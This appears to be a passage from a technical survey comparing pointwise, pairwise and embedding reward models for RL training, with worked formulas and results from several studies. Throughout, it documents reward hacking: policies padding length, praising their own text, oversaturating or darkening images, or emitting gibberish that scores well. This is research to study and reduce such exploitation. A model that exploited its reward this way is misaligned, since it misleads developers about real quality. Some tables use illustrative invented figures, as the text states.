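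The evidence from reworded prompts is less favorable to generative models. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of responses in different styles, with prompts that included paraphrases. Scalar models had the best balance between accuracy and consistency. Generative models tended to gain one at the expense of the other, and their accuracy fell sharply on writing tasks. Even the best of the 24 models chose correctly in only 70% of pairs. These were existing models with different training data, so the result is only weak evidence that architecture caused the difference, but it is a reason to test a generative model on reworded prompts.

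### Why benchmark accuracy says little about training

A reward model that generalizes better to a benchmark does not necessarily produce a better policy. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a reward model that was much better at ranking responses was only slightly better for training a policy.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their later performance. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They first had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

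They then used PPO to train that policy against 17 pointwise reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Reward models built from the same family as the policy and trained on similar prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies they produced were almost equally good, averaging around 60. Several of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. Some of these reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and others were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The reward model's starting model had a larger effect than its training prompts, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model.

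Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes, which may be why benchmark scores predicted its results so much better. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it to train one from their own policy's model family, rather than download the model itself. Likewise, when architectures are compared, an off-the-shelf judge may do worse than a pointwise model only because the pointwise model shares the policy's lineage. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show how badly each policy did with further training.

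Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a loose link even when the reward models had the same architecture and starting model. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and randomly flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the gold judge, with the other nine as imperfect copies. To measure how much a copy cost the policy, they calculated

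(gold gain from optimizing the copy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold judge)

If optimizing the gold judge raises gold reward by 2 points and optimizing the copy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

If errors were pure noise, accuracy would be a much better guide. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Wen and colleagues solve the resulting relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

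real share of a gain in reward = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

About 10% of a gain in measured reward is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. In this model, true quality rises more slowly than measured reward but never falls. In the best-of-n experiments, gold reward hardly fell with one gold judge, but with another it fell for nearly all the copies, including some of similar accuracy. Such falls require errors that get worse as optimization continues, and accuracy doesn't distinguish these from harmless noise. Architectures may well differ in whether their errors worsen this way, which would make accuracy even less informative for choosing between them.

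Some test sets predict the results of training better than others. For PPO, the most useful pairs had a very good response and a middling one, probably because a policy under strong optimization soon stops writing bad responses. For best-of-n, pairs with a middling response and a poor one worked better. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Expected calibration error barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

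### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

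(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Shrinking every score gap by a factor of ten divides the variance by 100 and makes this minimum time 4.6 times longer. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which would largely cancel this shrinkage, so the result applies most directly to methods that don't rescale.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The paper proves that the better of two reward models can therefore change with the starting policy, and a single benchmark ranking can't reflect that change.

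The experiments show how much the source of the training responses matters. The researchers trained five pointwise models with the same design and starting model, varying only how many training prompts had responses from the policy. The rest kept their original responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers deliberately compressed its score gaps. The table shows four of the six models.

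| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made from UltraFeedback would put the third model 13 points ahead of the first, although the third is 7 points worse on the responses it would have to score. Reward models with this profile trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The perfect ranker raised gold reward more slowly than several less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy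 had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately handicapped.

High variance makes training faster but does not make it safer. Among four public reward models in a second experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in measured reward. It was also inaccurate, so the rise in gold reward did not match the rise in measured reward.

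These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses sampled from the policy's starting model. The reason may be that their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses. The reward models here learned from different responses, so accuracy on the policy's responses can fall while accuracy on other responses rises.

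The source of the training responses matters for reasoning judges too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on the policy's own outputs. It was a better source of reward than judges trained on other outputs and larger judges without special training, including GPT-OSS-120B.

More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues found that some partly trained reasoning judges produced better policies than the final, more accurate versions. Their reasoning judges were also more accurate than their non-reasoning judges at every size, but the non-reasoning judges usually produced higher-rated policies. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of this difference.

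### Rescoring responses from successive checkpoints

The most direct test is a short pilot run, in which a stronger judge checks the reward model on what the policy actually writes. Raychev and colleagues saved responses to a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps, which is a good pattern to follow:

1. Set aside about 500 prompts that the policy won't train on. Sample two responses to each from the starting policy and from every saved checkpoint.
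2. Compare a response from each checkpoint with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. Record how often the reward model prefers the later response and how often the stronger judge does. Show the judge each pair in both orders.
3. Compare the two responses from the same checkpoint, and record how often the reward model and the judge agree on the better one.

The results might look like these invented figures:

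| Step | Reward model prefers the later response | Judge prefers the later response | Agreement within the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 100 | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| 200 | 81% | 69% | 66% |
| 300 | 90% | 62% | 57% |

Between steps 200 and 300, the reward model's preference for the policy's new responses grows while the judge's shrinks. If the judge is right, this is over-optimization. With 500 prompts, each of the judge's percentages has a margin of error of about 4 points. The drop from 69% to 62% is therefore probably real, but a drop of 2 or 3 points would not be convincing.

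Agreement within a checkpoint had already started to fall by step 200, but this is a less specific warning because agreement can also fall without any exploitation. As training makes a policy's responses more alike, it becomes harder to say which of two is better. Counting only the pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict whichever response comes first reduces this problem.

The saved responses can also show what kind of shift is responsible. Breaking the results down by subject shows whether the disagreement is concentrated in areas missing from the preference data. Another model can paraphrase the late responses to test whether wording is responsible. If the reward model scores the paraphrases much lower than the originals while the judge rates both equally highly, the policy had been earning reward for its phrasing. The paraphrases should also be checked for changes in meaning,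 since Razin and colleagues found one such change in the 40 they read.

As with any gold judge, the judge should come from a different model family than the reward model, and people should label a sample of pairs from the late checkpoints.

Each candidate reward model needs its own pilot run, because a reward model usually looks more robust than it is when the policy wasn't trained against it. Scoring one run's responses with the other candidate can still reveal an error that the two share. If both overrate the same responses from late in the run, switching between them won't remove that error.

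## Training on scores compared with training on pairwise comparisons

In four experiments, researchers trained the same policy once against a pointwise model and once against a pairwise one, and all four teams report less exploitation with the pairwise model. Each team also changed how it turned the model's output into a reward, so none of these main comparisons isolates the effect of the architecture. One team ran a further experiment that changed only this step, and the change removed much of the visible exploitation.

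### How comparisons become rewards

For a response in a group of G, the win-rate reward described earlier is

w = comparisons won / (G − 1)

Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. If every comparison has a winner, the group's average win rate is always one half, because each win for one response is a loss for another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as a zero-sum tournament. The average reward can't rise however much the policy improves, so a developer needs another measure of progress. A response of fixed quality also gets a lower reward as training goes on, because the responses it is compared with get better.

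The alternative is to compare each response with a single reference response. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the group size instead of its square. Xu and colleagues sample several responses from the starting policy and use the one that a pointwise model scores highest as the reference, although they call it the ground truth. In tests on a smaller policy, the average benchmark score was 39.2 with a single random sample as the reference, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. They attribute the decline to the pointwise model, whose highest scores become less trustworthy as it chooses from more samples. A pairwise reward can therefore inherit errors from the pointwise model used to choose its reference.

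The worst of five samples made a better reference than a random one, scoring 40.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency, because a random reference is strong on some prompts and weak on others, so what it means to beat it varies from prompt to prompt. The differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the order.

A reference can also come from the group itself. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one of the policy's responses at random and compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, with no further normalization. Averaged over all possible references, this advantage equals 2w − 1, where w is the response's win rate, so the method estimates each win rate from one comparison. The estimate is poor when the reference is unusually good or bad, because almost every response then gets the same verdict. With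 groups of 16, the method drops a prompt if 13 or more verdicts agree.

### Order effects and cycles

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, showed three general-purpose vision-language models the same pairs of images in both orders. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because a model that picks a different image when the order is reversed is counted as right once and wrong once for that pair.

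| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdicts that change with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

The 8-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models are equally accurate on the pairs where their verdicts are consistent. The larger model is more accurate overall only because its verdicts are consistent on more pairs.

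The order in which a judge sees two responses can distort win rates. In an extreme case, the judge always picks the response it sees first. If the training code numbers eight responses and shows each pair once, with the lower number first, the win rates run evenly from 1 down to 0. They depend only on the numbering, even though they look like an ideal training signal. The policy can't exploit this, because the numbering is random, but the noise hides any real differences between the responses. Position bias does less harm when every response is compared with the same reference in the same position, because it then shifts all the rewards in a group by a similar amount.

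How often a judge's verdict stays the same when the two responses are swapped is a better test of position bias than how often it picks the first response. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, while an early version of their own judge favored the second. Further training on both orders brought the rate at which their judge picked the first response close to 50%. But a judge that picked the first response on half the prompts and the second on the rest, regardless of quality, would also have a rate of 50%.

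Cycles cause a different problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and the policy currently writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win, the expected win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does. The policy could keep cycling indefinitely, even though each update seems to be an improvement. Gao and colleagues prove that when comparisons contribute to the reward in this one-sided way, GRPO's update is generally not the gradient of any fixed objective, so training isn't guaranteed to settle. Their experiments used rewards for diversity instead of learned judges, so they don't show how often real judges cause cycling.

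A fixed reference prevents the cycling but does not remove the underlying inconsistency. If the reference is B, the policy learns to write A and avoid C, even though C beats A.

### Pref-GRPO

In the most informative experiment, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. The baseline runs used rewards from two pointwise models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. In the Pref-GRPO run, a pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared the images, and each image's reward was its win rate.

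The main test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts with one to five specific requirements each. Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether the images meet them, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks. The table also gives the average UnifiedReward score of each policy's images and their score from a separate aesthetic model that no run used for training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
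|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.30 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 3.09 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Exploitation was visible in the images. With HPSv2, colors became increasingly saturated, and image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, images gradually became unnaturally dark. The pairwise run showed neither change. Wang and colleagues show sample images beside reward curves but do not report a gold judge's score at each step, so it is hard to say how much quality each run lost or when.

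The table shows that a learned quality measure can easily miss the problem. The aesthetic model and two other independent image-quality models rated the HPSv2 policy above the untrained one, even though its images were oversaturated and met fewer of the prompts' requirements. The UnifiedReward policy is a milder case because it followed prompts better than before training. It exploited its reward model only in the broader sense that some of the reward it gained did not reflect improvement.

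The pairwise run's lead of 5.84 points over the UnifiedReward run could come from reading two images together, from UnifiedReward-Think's reasoning before its verdict, or from using a win rate instead of a score as the reward. The fourth row of the table isolates the effect of the win rate. For that run, Wang and colleagues scored each image with UnifiedReward as before, then counted how many others in its group it outscored. The reward model, its scores and its ranking of the images stayed the same.

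This conversion removed much of the drift towards dark images, so the form of the reward explains much of the reduction in exploitation that might otherwise be credited to the pairwise architecture. The conversion helped prompt-following much less, adding 0.70 points on UniGenBench, while switching to the pairwise model added another 5.14. That second gain combines the effects of comparing images directly, reasoning, and any differences in how the two models were trained. The results don't include the variation between repeated runs, so the 0.70-point gain could be noise.

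The policy trained on win rates ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained directly on UnifiedReward's scores (3.20 against 3.14) and showed less drift, so converting scores to win rates didn't simply slow learning. Besides limiting exploitation, win rates may also help the policy learn.

Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the pairwise model's verdicts at random during training, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. This suggests that training tolerates random errors, but not that it resists exploitation, because a policy can only learn to trigger errors that are consistent. The reported number of model calls matches one verdict per pair, so the win rates probably include uncorrected order effects too.

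### Whether normalization explains the difference

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. When a pointwise model gives similar images nearly equal scores, this division magnifies trivial differences, an effect they call illusory advantage. They argue that win rates from pairwise comparisons avoid it because they spread out between 0 and 1.

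The problem with this explanation is that GRPO normalizes the win rates too. Its advantages have a variance of 1 in any group whose rewards aren't all equal, however spread out the rewards were before normalization. The derivation shows that the gradient contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, but that factor multiplies reward gaps that shrink along with the standard deviation.

What the conversion changes is how the group's advantages are distributed among its responses:

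| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.71 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.90 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |

Win rates cap the outlier's advantage and enlarge the small gaps among the rest. The difference in advantage between the responses scoring 0.70 and 0.72 grows from 0.24 to 1.79. If the last score were 0.73 instead of 0.90, the two methods would give exactly the same advantages. Win rates therefore offer no protection in the case the explanation describes, a tight cluster of evenly spaced scores, and they can enlarge trivial gaps when one response stands out.

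The earlier example shows how using win rates can worsen the effect of length bias. When one response was truly better, the longest response had an advantage of −0.39 on raw scores. On win rates, its advantage was +0.45 because it beat two of the other three responses purely by being longer.

A more plausible explanation for the ablation result is that win rates cap the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, a single extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, but without ties the highest advantage from win rates is 1.53. If the policy first discovers an exploit through a few images with unusually high scores, win rates would reinforce those images less. Nobody appears to have tested this. A test could cap the advantages from ordinary scores at 1.53 and check whether the drift shrinks by as much as it did in the ablation. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping would only slow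 the drift, but they don't report a run with clipping.

The first half of their explanation, that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise, has better support. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division when training language models with a Bradley–Terry reward improved results on two chat benchmarks and made responses more varied. Dropping it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

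That result favors removing the division over switching to win rates, though the two changes can also work together. If a judge's verdicts on eight equally good responses are independent coin flips, the responses' win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks them consistently. Without the division, the group that the judge can't rank would affect the policy less than the consistently ranked group, rather than equally.

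### A pairwise and a pointwise head on the same backbone

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, compared two reward models that share much more of their design. They were training a video generator to show cars in unusual situations, such as spinning or rolling over. Both reward models used the same frozen image encoder, and neither wrote any reasoning. The pointwise model scored each picture of a car with a small network. The pairwise model joined the encoder's vectors for two pictures, in both orders, and passed them through a small network to get the scores s₁₂ and s₂₁:

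P(1 preferred to 2) = σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2)

Swapping the pictures changes only the sign of the difference, so their order can't affect how this model ranks them. The encoder processes each picture only once, so the extra comparisons add little computation.

The pairwise model was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise model on 91%. After 200 training steps on five driving situations, the pairwise run had improved the cars' appearance more than the pointwise run, which sometimes introduced artifacts that Zhang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They compared the runs by eye, from sample frames.

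Even in this comparison, the two runs converted model outputs into rewards differently. The pointwise run used raw scores, while the pairwise run used win rates and counted a win only if the model was more than 85% confident. No run used win rates computed from the pointwise scores. The pointwise model also had an unnecessary handicap. Its scores could range only from 0 to 1, but its training loss used the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so it could never predict a preference stronger than σ(1), or 73%. Such a loss keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even after the model ranks the pairs correctly. This may have made the model less accurate and its reward less informative for the policy.

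### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues provide the strongest measurements of exploitation in text, but the two runs they compared differed in many ways. Both trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese creative writing. One used GRPO with a pointwise reward model. The other, which produced the policy called Writing-Zero, used a judge that reads two responses, writes criteria and a critique, and scores each response from 0 to 10. This second run rewarded each response by comparing it with a random member of its group.

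They directly measured two known exploits: excessive length and passages where the policy explains how well its own text meets the request. For comparison, the table includes a model that Jia and colleagues had fine-tuned on example responses.

| Policy | Average response length | Average length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pointwise scores | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |
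| Fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 |

The policy in the pointwise run also began to produce unreadable text. It scored 2.83 on an in-house test, where Writing-Zero scored 3.84, but it scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, where Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues attribute the 8.87 to reward hacking.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the pointwise reward model. It picked the better response in 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs on two in-house writing datasets, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the pointwise model. Its advantage in training therefore can't come from higher accuracy on held-out pairs. It could come from reading two responses, from reasoning, or from the capped reward of +1 or −1. The models also learned from different data, about 200,000 preference pairs of all kinds for the pointwise model and about 10,000 selected writing pairs for the judge. A run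 that gave +1 or −1 based on whether a response's pointwise score was higher than the reference's would have shown how much the reward's form contributed.

The in-house test is evidence that a pointwise architecture doesn't make gibberish score highly. Jia and colleagues scored the unreadable policy with another pointwise model, trained on human preferences for responses to the test prompts, and it received a low score. However, no policy had trained against this second model, so the result doesn't show that the model would have withstood optimization.

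When both runs began from the fine-tuned model instead of the base model, the pairwise run's lead on the in-house test fell from 1.01 to 0.24. People who compared those two policies on 166 prompts preferred the pairwise-trained one 28 times and the other 18 times, and rated the remaining 120 as equal. A split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance.

### Pairwise-RL

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using as the reward either a pointwise model's score or a pairwise model's probability that the response beats the reference response. The pairwise run scored 52.3 on their internal benchmarks, and the pointwise run scored 50.9. The pairwise run also did better on six of eight public benchmarks, with its largest gains in reasoning and instruction-following, but worse on one coding test and one reasoning test.

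They attribute the reasoning gains to less reward hacking, but they didn't measure reward hacking. They report no gold judge's scores during training, no response lengths and no counts of particular exploits. They chose a weak KL penalty because they considered the pairwise reward robust. The policy's good final scores are consistent with that, but they don't show how far measured reward had diverged from true quality.

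The pairwise reward model was also more accurate. It scored 69.5% against 65.8% on pairs from the same source as its training data, and 74.4% against 70.9% on pairs from elsewhere, though the two models were about equal on RewardBench. The higher accuracy may be enough to explain a 1.4-point gain.

The reference gave the pairwise run a second advantage. PPO trains a value model to predict the final reward from a partial response, and Xu and colleagues found that this model worked better when it also had access to the reference. In tests on a smaller policy, that access raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9. The main pairwise run also gave the value model the reference. Xu and colleagues' pointwise formula uses the reference too, but they report no training run with that formula. Such a run would have separated the effect of the reference from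 the effect of processing two responses together.

### The case for scoring responses one at a time

The simplest argument for pointwise rewards is that they take less computation. In Wang and colleagues' timings, computing the reward for groups of eight took 3 seconds per step with UnifiedReward and 7 seconds with the pairwise model. For groups of 16, the times were 5 and 22 seconds, respectively. Bai and colleagues use groups of 24 images in some runs, and each group requires 24 evaluations with a pointwise model or 276 comparisons with a pairwise one. A larger group gives the policy more chances to produce something good, so the extra computation a pairwise model needs may be better used for larger groups.

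Pointwise rewards also don't depend on which other responses are in the group, and they avoid both order effects and cycles. They can give two equally good responses the same score, whereas a pairwise judge that has to pick a winner creates a difference for the policy to exploit. Bai and colleagues' pointwise model, TRM, gave both images the same score in 12% of pairs on one benchmark and 21% on another. The images in some of those pairs surely differed in quality, so allowing ties is a trade-off.

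A pointwise model can still learn from comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on preference pairs. Like Song and colleagues, they found that a Bradley–Terry reward kept pushing the scores of better and worse responses further apart, so they rewarded the model only for separating the scores by a set margin, with no extra reward for a larger gap.

TRM writes out criteria and checks them before it scores an image, so its results roughly indicate how much reasoning can help without comparisons. Training FLUX.1-dev against TRM raised the generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, by 7 points. When Wang and colleagues trained the same generator, its score rose by 7.6 points with the pairwise reasoning model and 4.4 with UnifiedReward's scores. The training prompts and settings differed, but the similar gains with TRM and the pairwise model suggest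 that reasoning may account for a good part of Pref-GRPO's advantage.

A pointwise judge may apply a slightly different standard each time it runs. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured how much rewards varied when a judge evaluated the same responses repeatedly. The average variance was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked the whole group at once. The two methods assign rewards differently, so part of the gap may come from the scale of the rewards rather than the judge's consistency. Ranking a whole group also takes only one call to the judge, while the number of calls needed to compare every pair grows quadratically with the size of the group.

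Developers who already have a pointwise model can compute win rates from its scores without running it again, as Wang and colleagues did. However, the win rates keep every mistake in the model's ranking. For example, if the model scores darker images higher, darker images will also have higher win rates.

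## Training on rewards computed from embeddings

An embedding reward needs only one pass through an encoder per response, and the encoder can be much smaller than the policy. It therefore avoids the slowdown that pairwise rewards have in large groups. Most embedding rewards measure how close a response is to a reference answer. Preference embeddings instead use vectors to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

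### Measuring closeness to a reference

The simplest embedding reward turns each text into one vector and takes the cosine similarity between the vectors. A reward can also compare the output with the prompt, as HPSv2 does for images. The policy trained on HPSv2 produced images with oversaturated colors.

BERTScore keeps one vector per token. An encoder such as BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions, gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore matches each token in the response to the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these cosines is the precision, P. Matching each reference token to the response in the same way gives the recall, R. The reward is usually

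F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Padding tends to lower precision and omissions tend to lower recall, so this reward gives a policy less reason to write long responses than many pointwise reward models do.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefBERT, which takes the reference and the response as a single input so that attention can compare their words directly. A linear layer and a sigmoid turn the resulting vector into a score between 0 and 1. The encoder has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 responses rated for quality from 1 to 5. PrefBERT is closer to a small pointwise model with access to a reference answer than to a similarity measure.

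### What lies close to the reference

Cosine similarity and BERTScore can't exceed 1, the score the reference text gets, so no single feature can raise the reward without limit, as one can with an unbounded pointwise score. But a policy could still exploit the reward, because many other texts score almost as high as the reference, including some that mean the opposite.

Suppose the reference is "Cold makes bread go stale faster" and a response changes "faster" to "slower". If the five unchanged words have cosines of 0.98 with their counterparts and the changed word has 0.85, BERTScore is

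(5 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 6 = 0.96

A correct paraphrase, "Refrigeration speeds up staling", might have a cosine of about 0.75 for every word, and so score about 0.75. These cosines are invented, but the score is an average over words, so a single error affects it less as texts get longer. In a 200-word answer, a wrong number that lowers one word's cosine by 0.3 reduces the score by only 0.0015, if the vectors of the other words barely change.

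### What policies learned from similarity rewards

A policy in an early experiment satisfied such a reward with a few templates. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a small network to write sentences like those in a collection of books. There were no prompts, so every sentence in the collection served as a reference. The reward for each word depended on how close its vector was to stored vectors for the same word in the books. With this reward alone, the policy kept repeating function words and punctuation.

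Schmidt and Hofmann then mixed the reward with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, giving the embedding part a weight of 0.25. Direct speech now appeared in 95% of the policy's sentences, compared with 40% of those in the books. Training on BLEU alone produced direct speech in 99% of sentences, so embeddings were not the main cause. GPT-2's perplexity, an independent check that gives lower values for more predictable text, also missed much of the problem. It was 118 for the policy's sentences and 111 for real ones, although the share of distinct four-word sequences had fallen from 97% to 21%.

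In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained GPT-2 policies with PPO, using answers from GPT-4o mini as references. The reward was the cosine between the embeddings of the policy's answer and the reference, raised to the fourth power, with negative cosines set to zero. The power widens the gaps between high cosines, so 0.8 and 0.9 become rewards of 0.41 and 0.66. On five short tasks, such as naming antonyms and copying sentences, this reward rose during training, while a reward for exactly correct answers stayed near zero.

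Plashchinsky reports no independent measure of quality, so it is unclear how much the policies improved. The exact-answer checker used to reward the baseline could also have counted the other policies' correct answers. When the task was to rewrite happy sentences as sad ones, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of the policy's outputs collapsed. Plashchinsky thinks the policy found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using them. The policy may have been exploiting the reward, since a stock sad sentence might be fairly close to most of the references, but a repetitive policy that did the task properly could produce the same reward curve.

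### A threshold and a language check

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, applied a cosine reward to Tibetan, a language with little training data. With s as the cosine between response and reference and τ as a threshold, the similarity reward is

R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

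If τ is 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 gives a reward of 0 and a cosine of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.6. The threshold stops GRPO from reinforcing differences between poor responses.

The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a response that mixes them can be close to the reference. To discourage mixing, Zhang and colleagues multiply R by 1.5, then add 1 if the response uses only one language. High similarity can outweigh this language check, although they call it a hard constraint. With τ at 0.5, a mixed-language response with a cosine of 0.95 gets a reward of 1.35, while a single-language response with a cosine of 0.6 gets 1.30.

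One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 Tibetan–Chinese translation examples and then ran GRPO on about 90,000 more. Average similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data reached 0.83, and GPT-5.2 preferred its translations 59.2% of the time, against 33.5% for the GRPO policy. On Tibetan headline writing, GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO policy by 51.2% to 35.1%. The GRPO translation policy also kept more of its ability to answer questions about Chinese texts.

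These results show that a cosine reward can be useful, but they barely test whether a policy can exploit it. The GRPO policy for translation ended up further from the references than a policy that imitated them, so it still had much more reward to gain.

A run that combined cosine similarity with BLEU but left out the language check produced mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Its average similarity was 0.23, well below the starting value. Exploiting the similarity reward should have raised that figure, so the run looks more like failed training than exploitation. Zhang and colleagues report no run with the cosine reward alone.

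### When similarity doesn't track content

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, found a similar lack of progress with BERTScore. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from a language model's internal activation. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and one round of DPO trained it to favor the highest-reward reconstruction over the lowest-reward one. The table compares three rewards. A language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, scored how well the reconstructions preserved the gist and details of the original texts.

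| Training reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore, so the model learned little from this reward and did not exploit it. The small falls in gist and detail could be noise. The other two runs are more informative. In both, the judge's content scores rose while BERTScore fell, so outputs can evidently preserve more of the original's content while becoming less similar to it.

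The same judge supplied the rewards and evaluated the results in those runs, so the measured gains may be exaggerated. A separate rule-based score for matching names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201 in the gist run. The reconstructions may have captured the subject better but gotten more details wrong, or the model may have learned to exploit the judge.

### Embedding rewards against a pointwise model

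Li and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on questions and writing tasks, keeping the prompts and training settings the same for every reward. The pointwise reward model, GRM-Llama-3B, was trained on preference pairs and scored responses without the reference answer. ROUGE-L, another baseline, measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares with the reference.

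After training, GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also rated the 3-billion-parameter policies' responses to 150 prompts, without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training reward | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | GPT-4 rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Average words, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
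| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Pointwise model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

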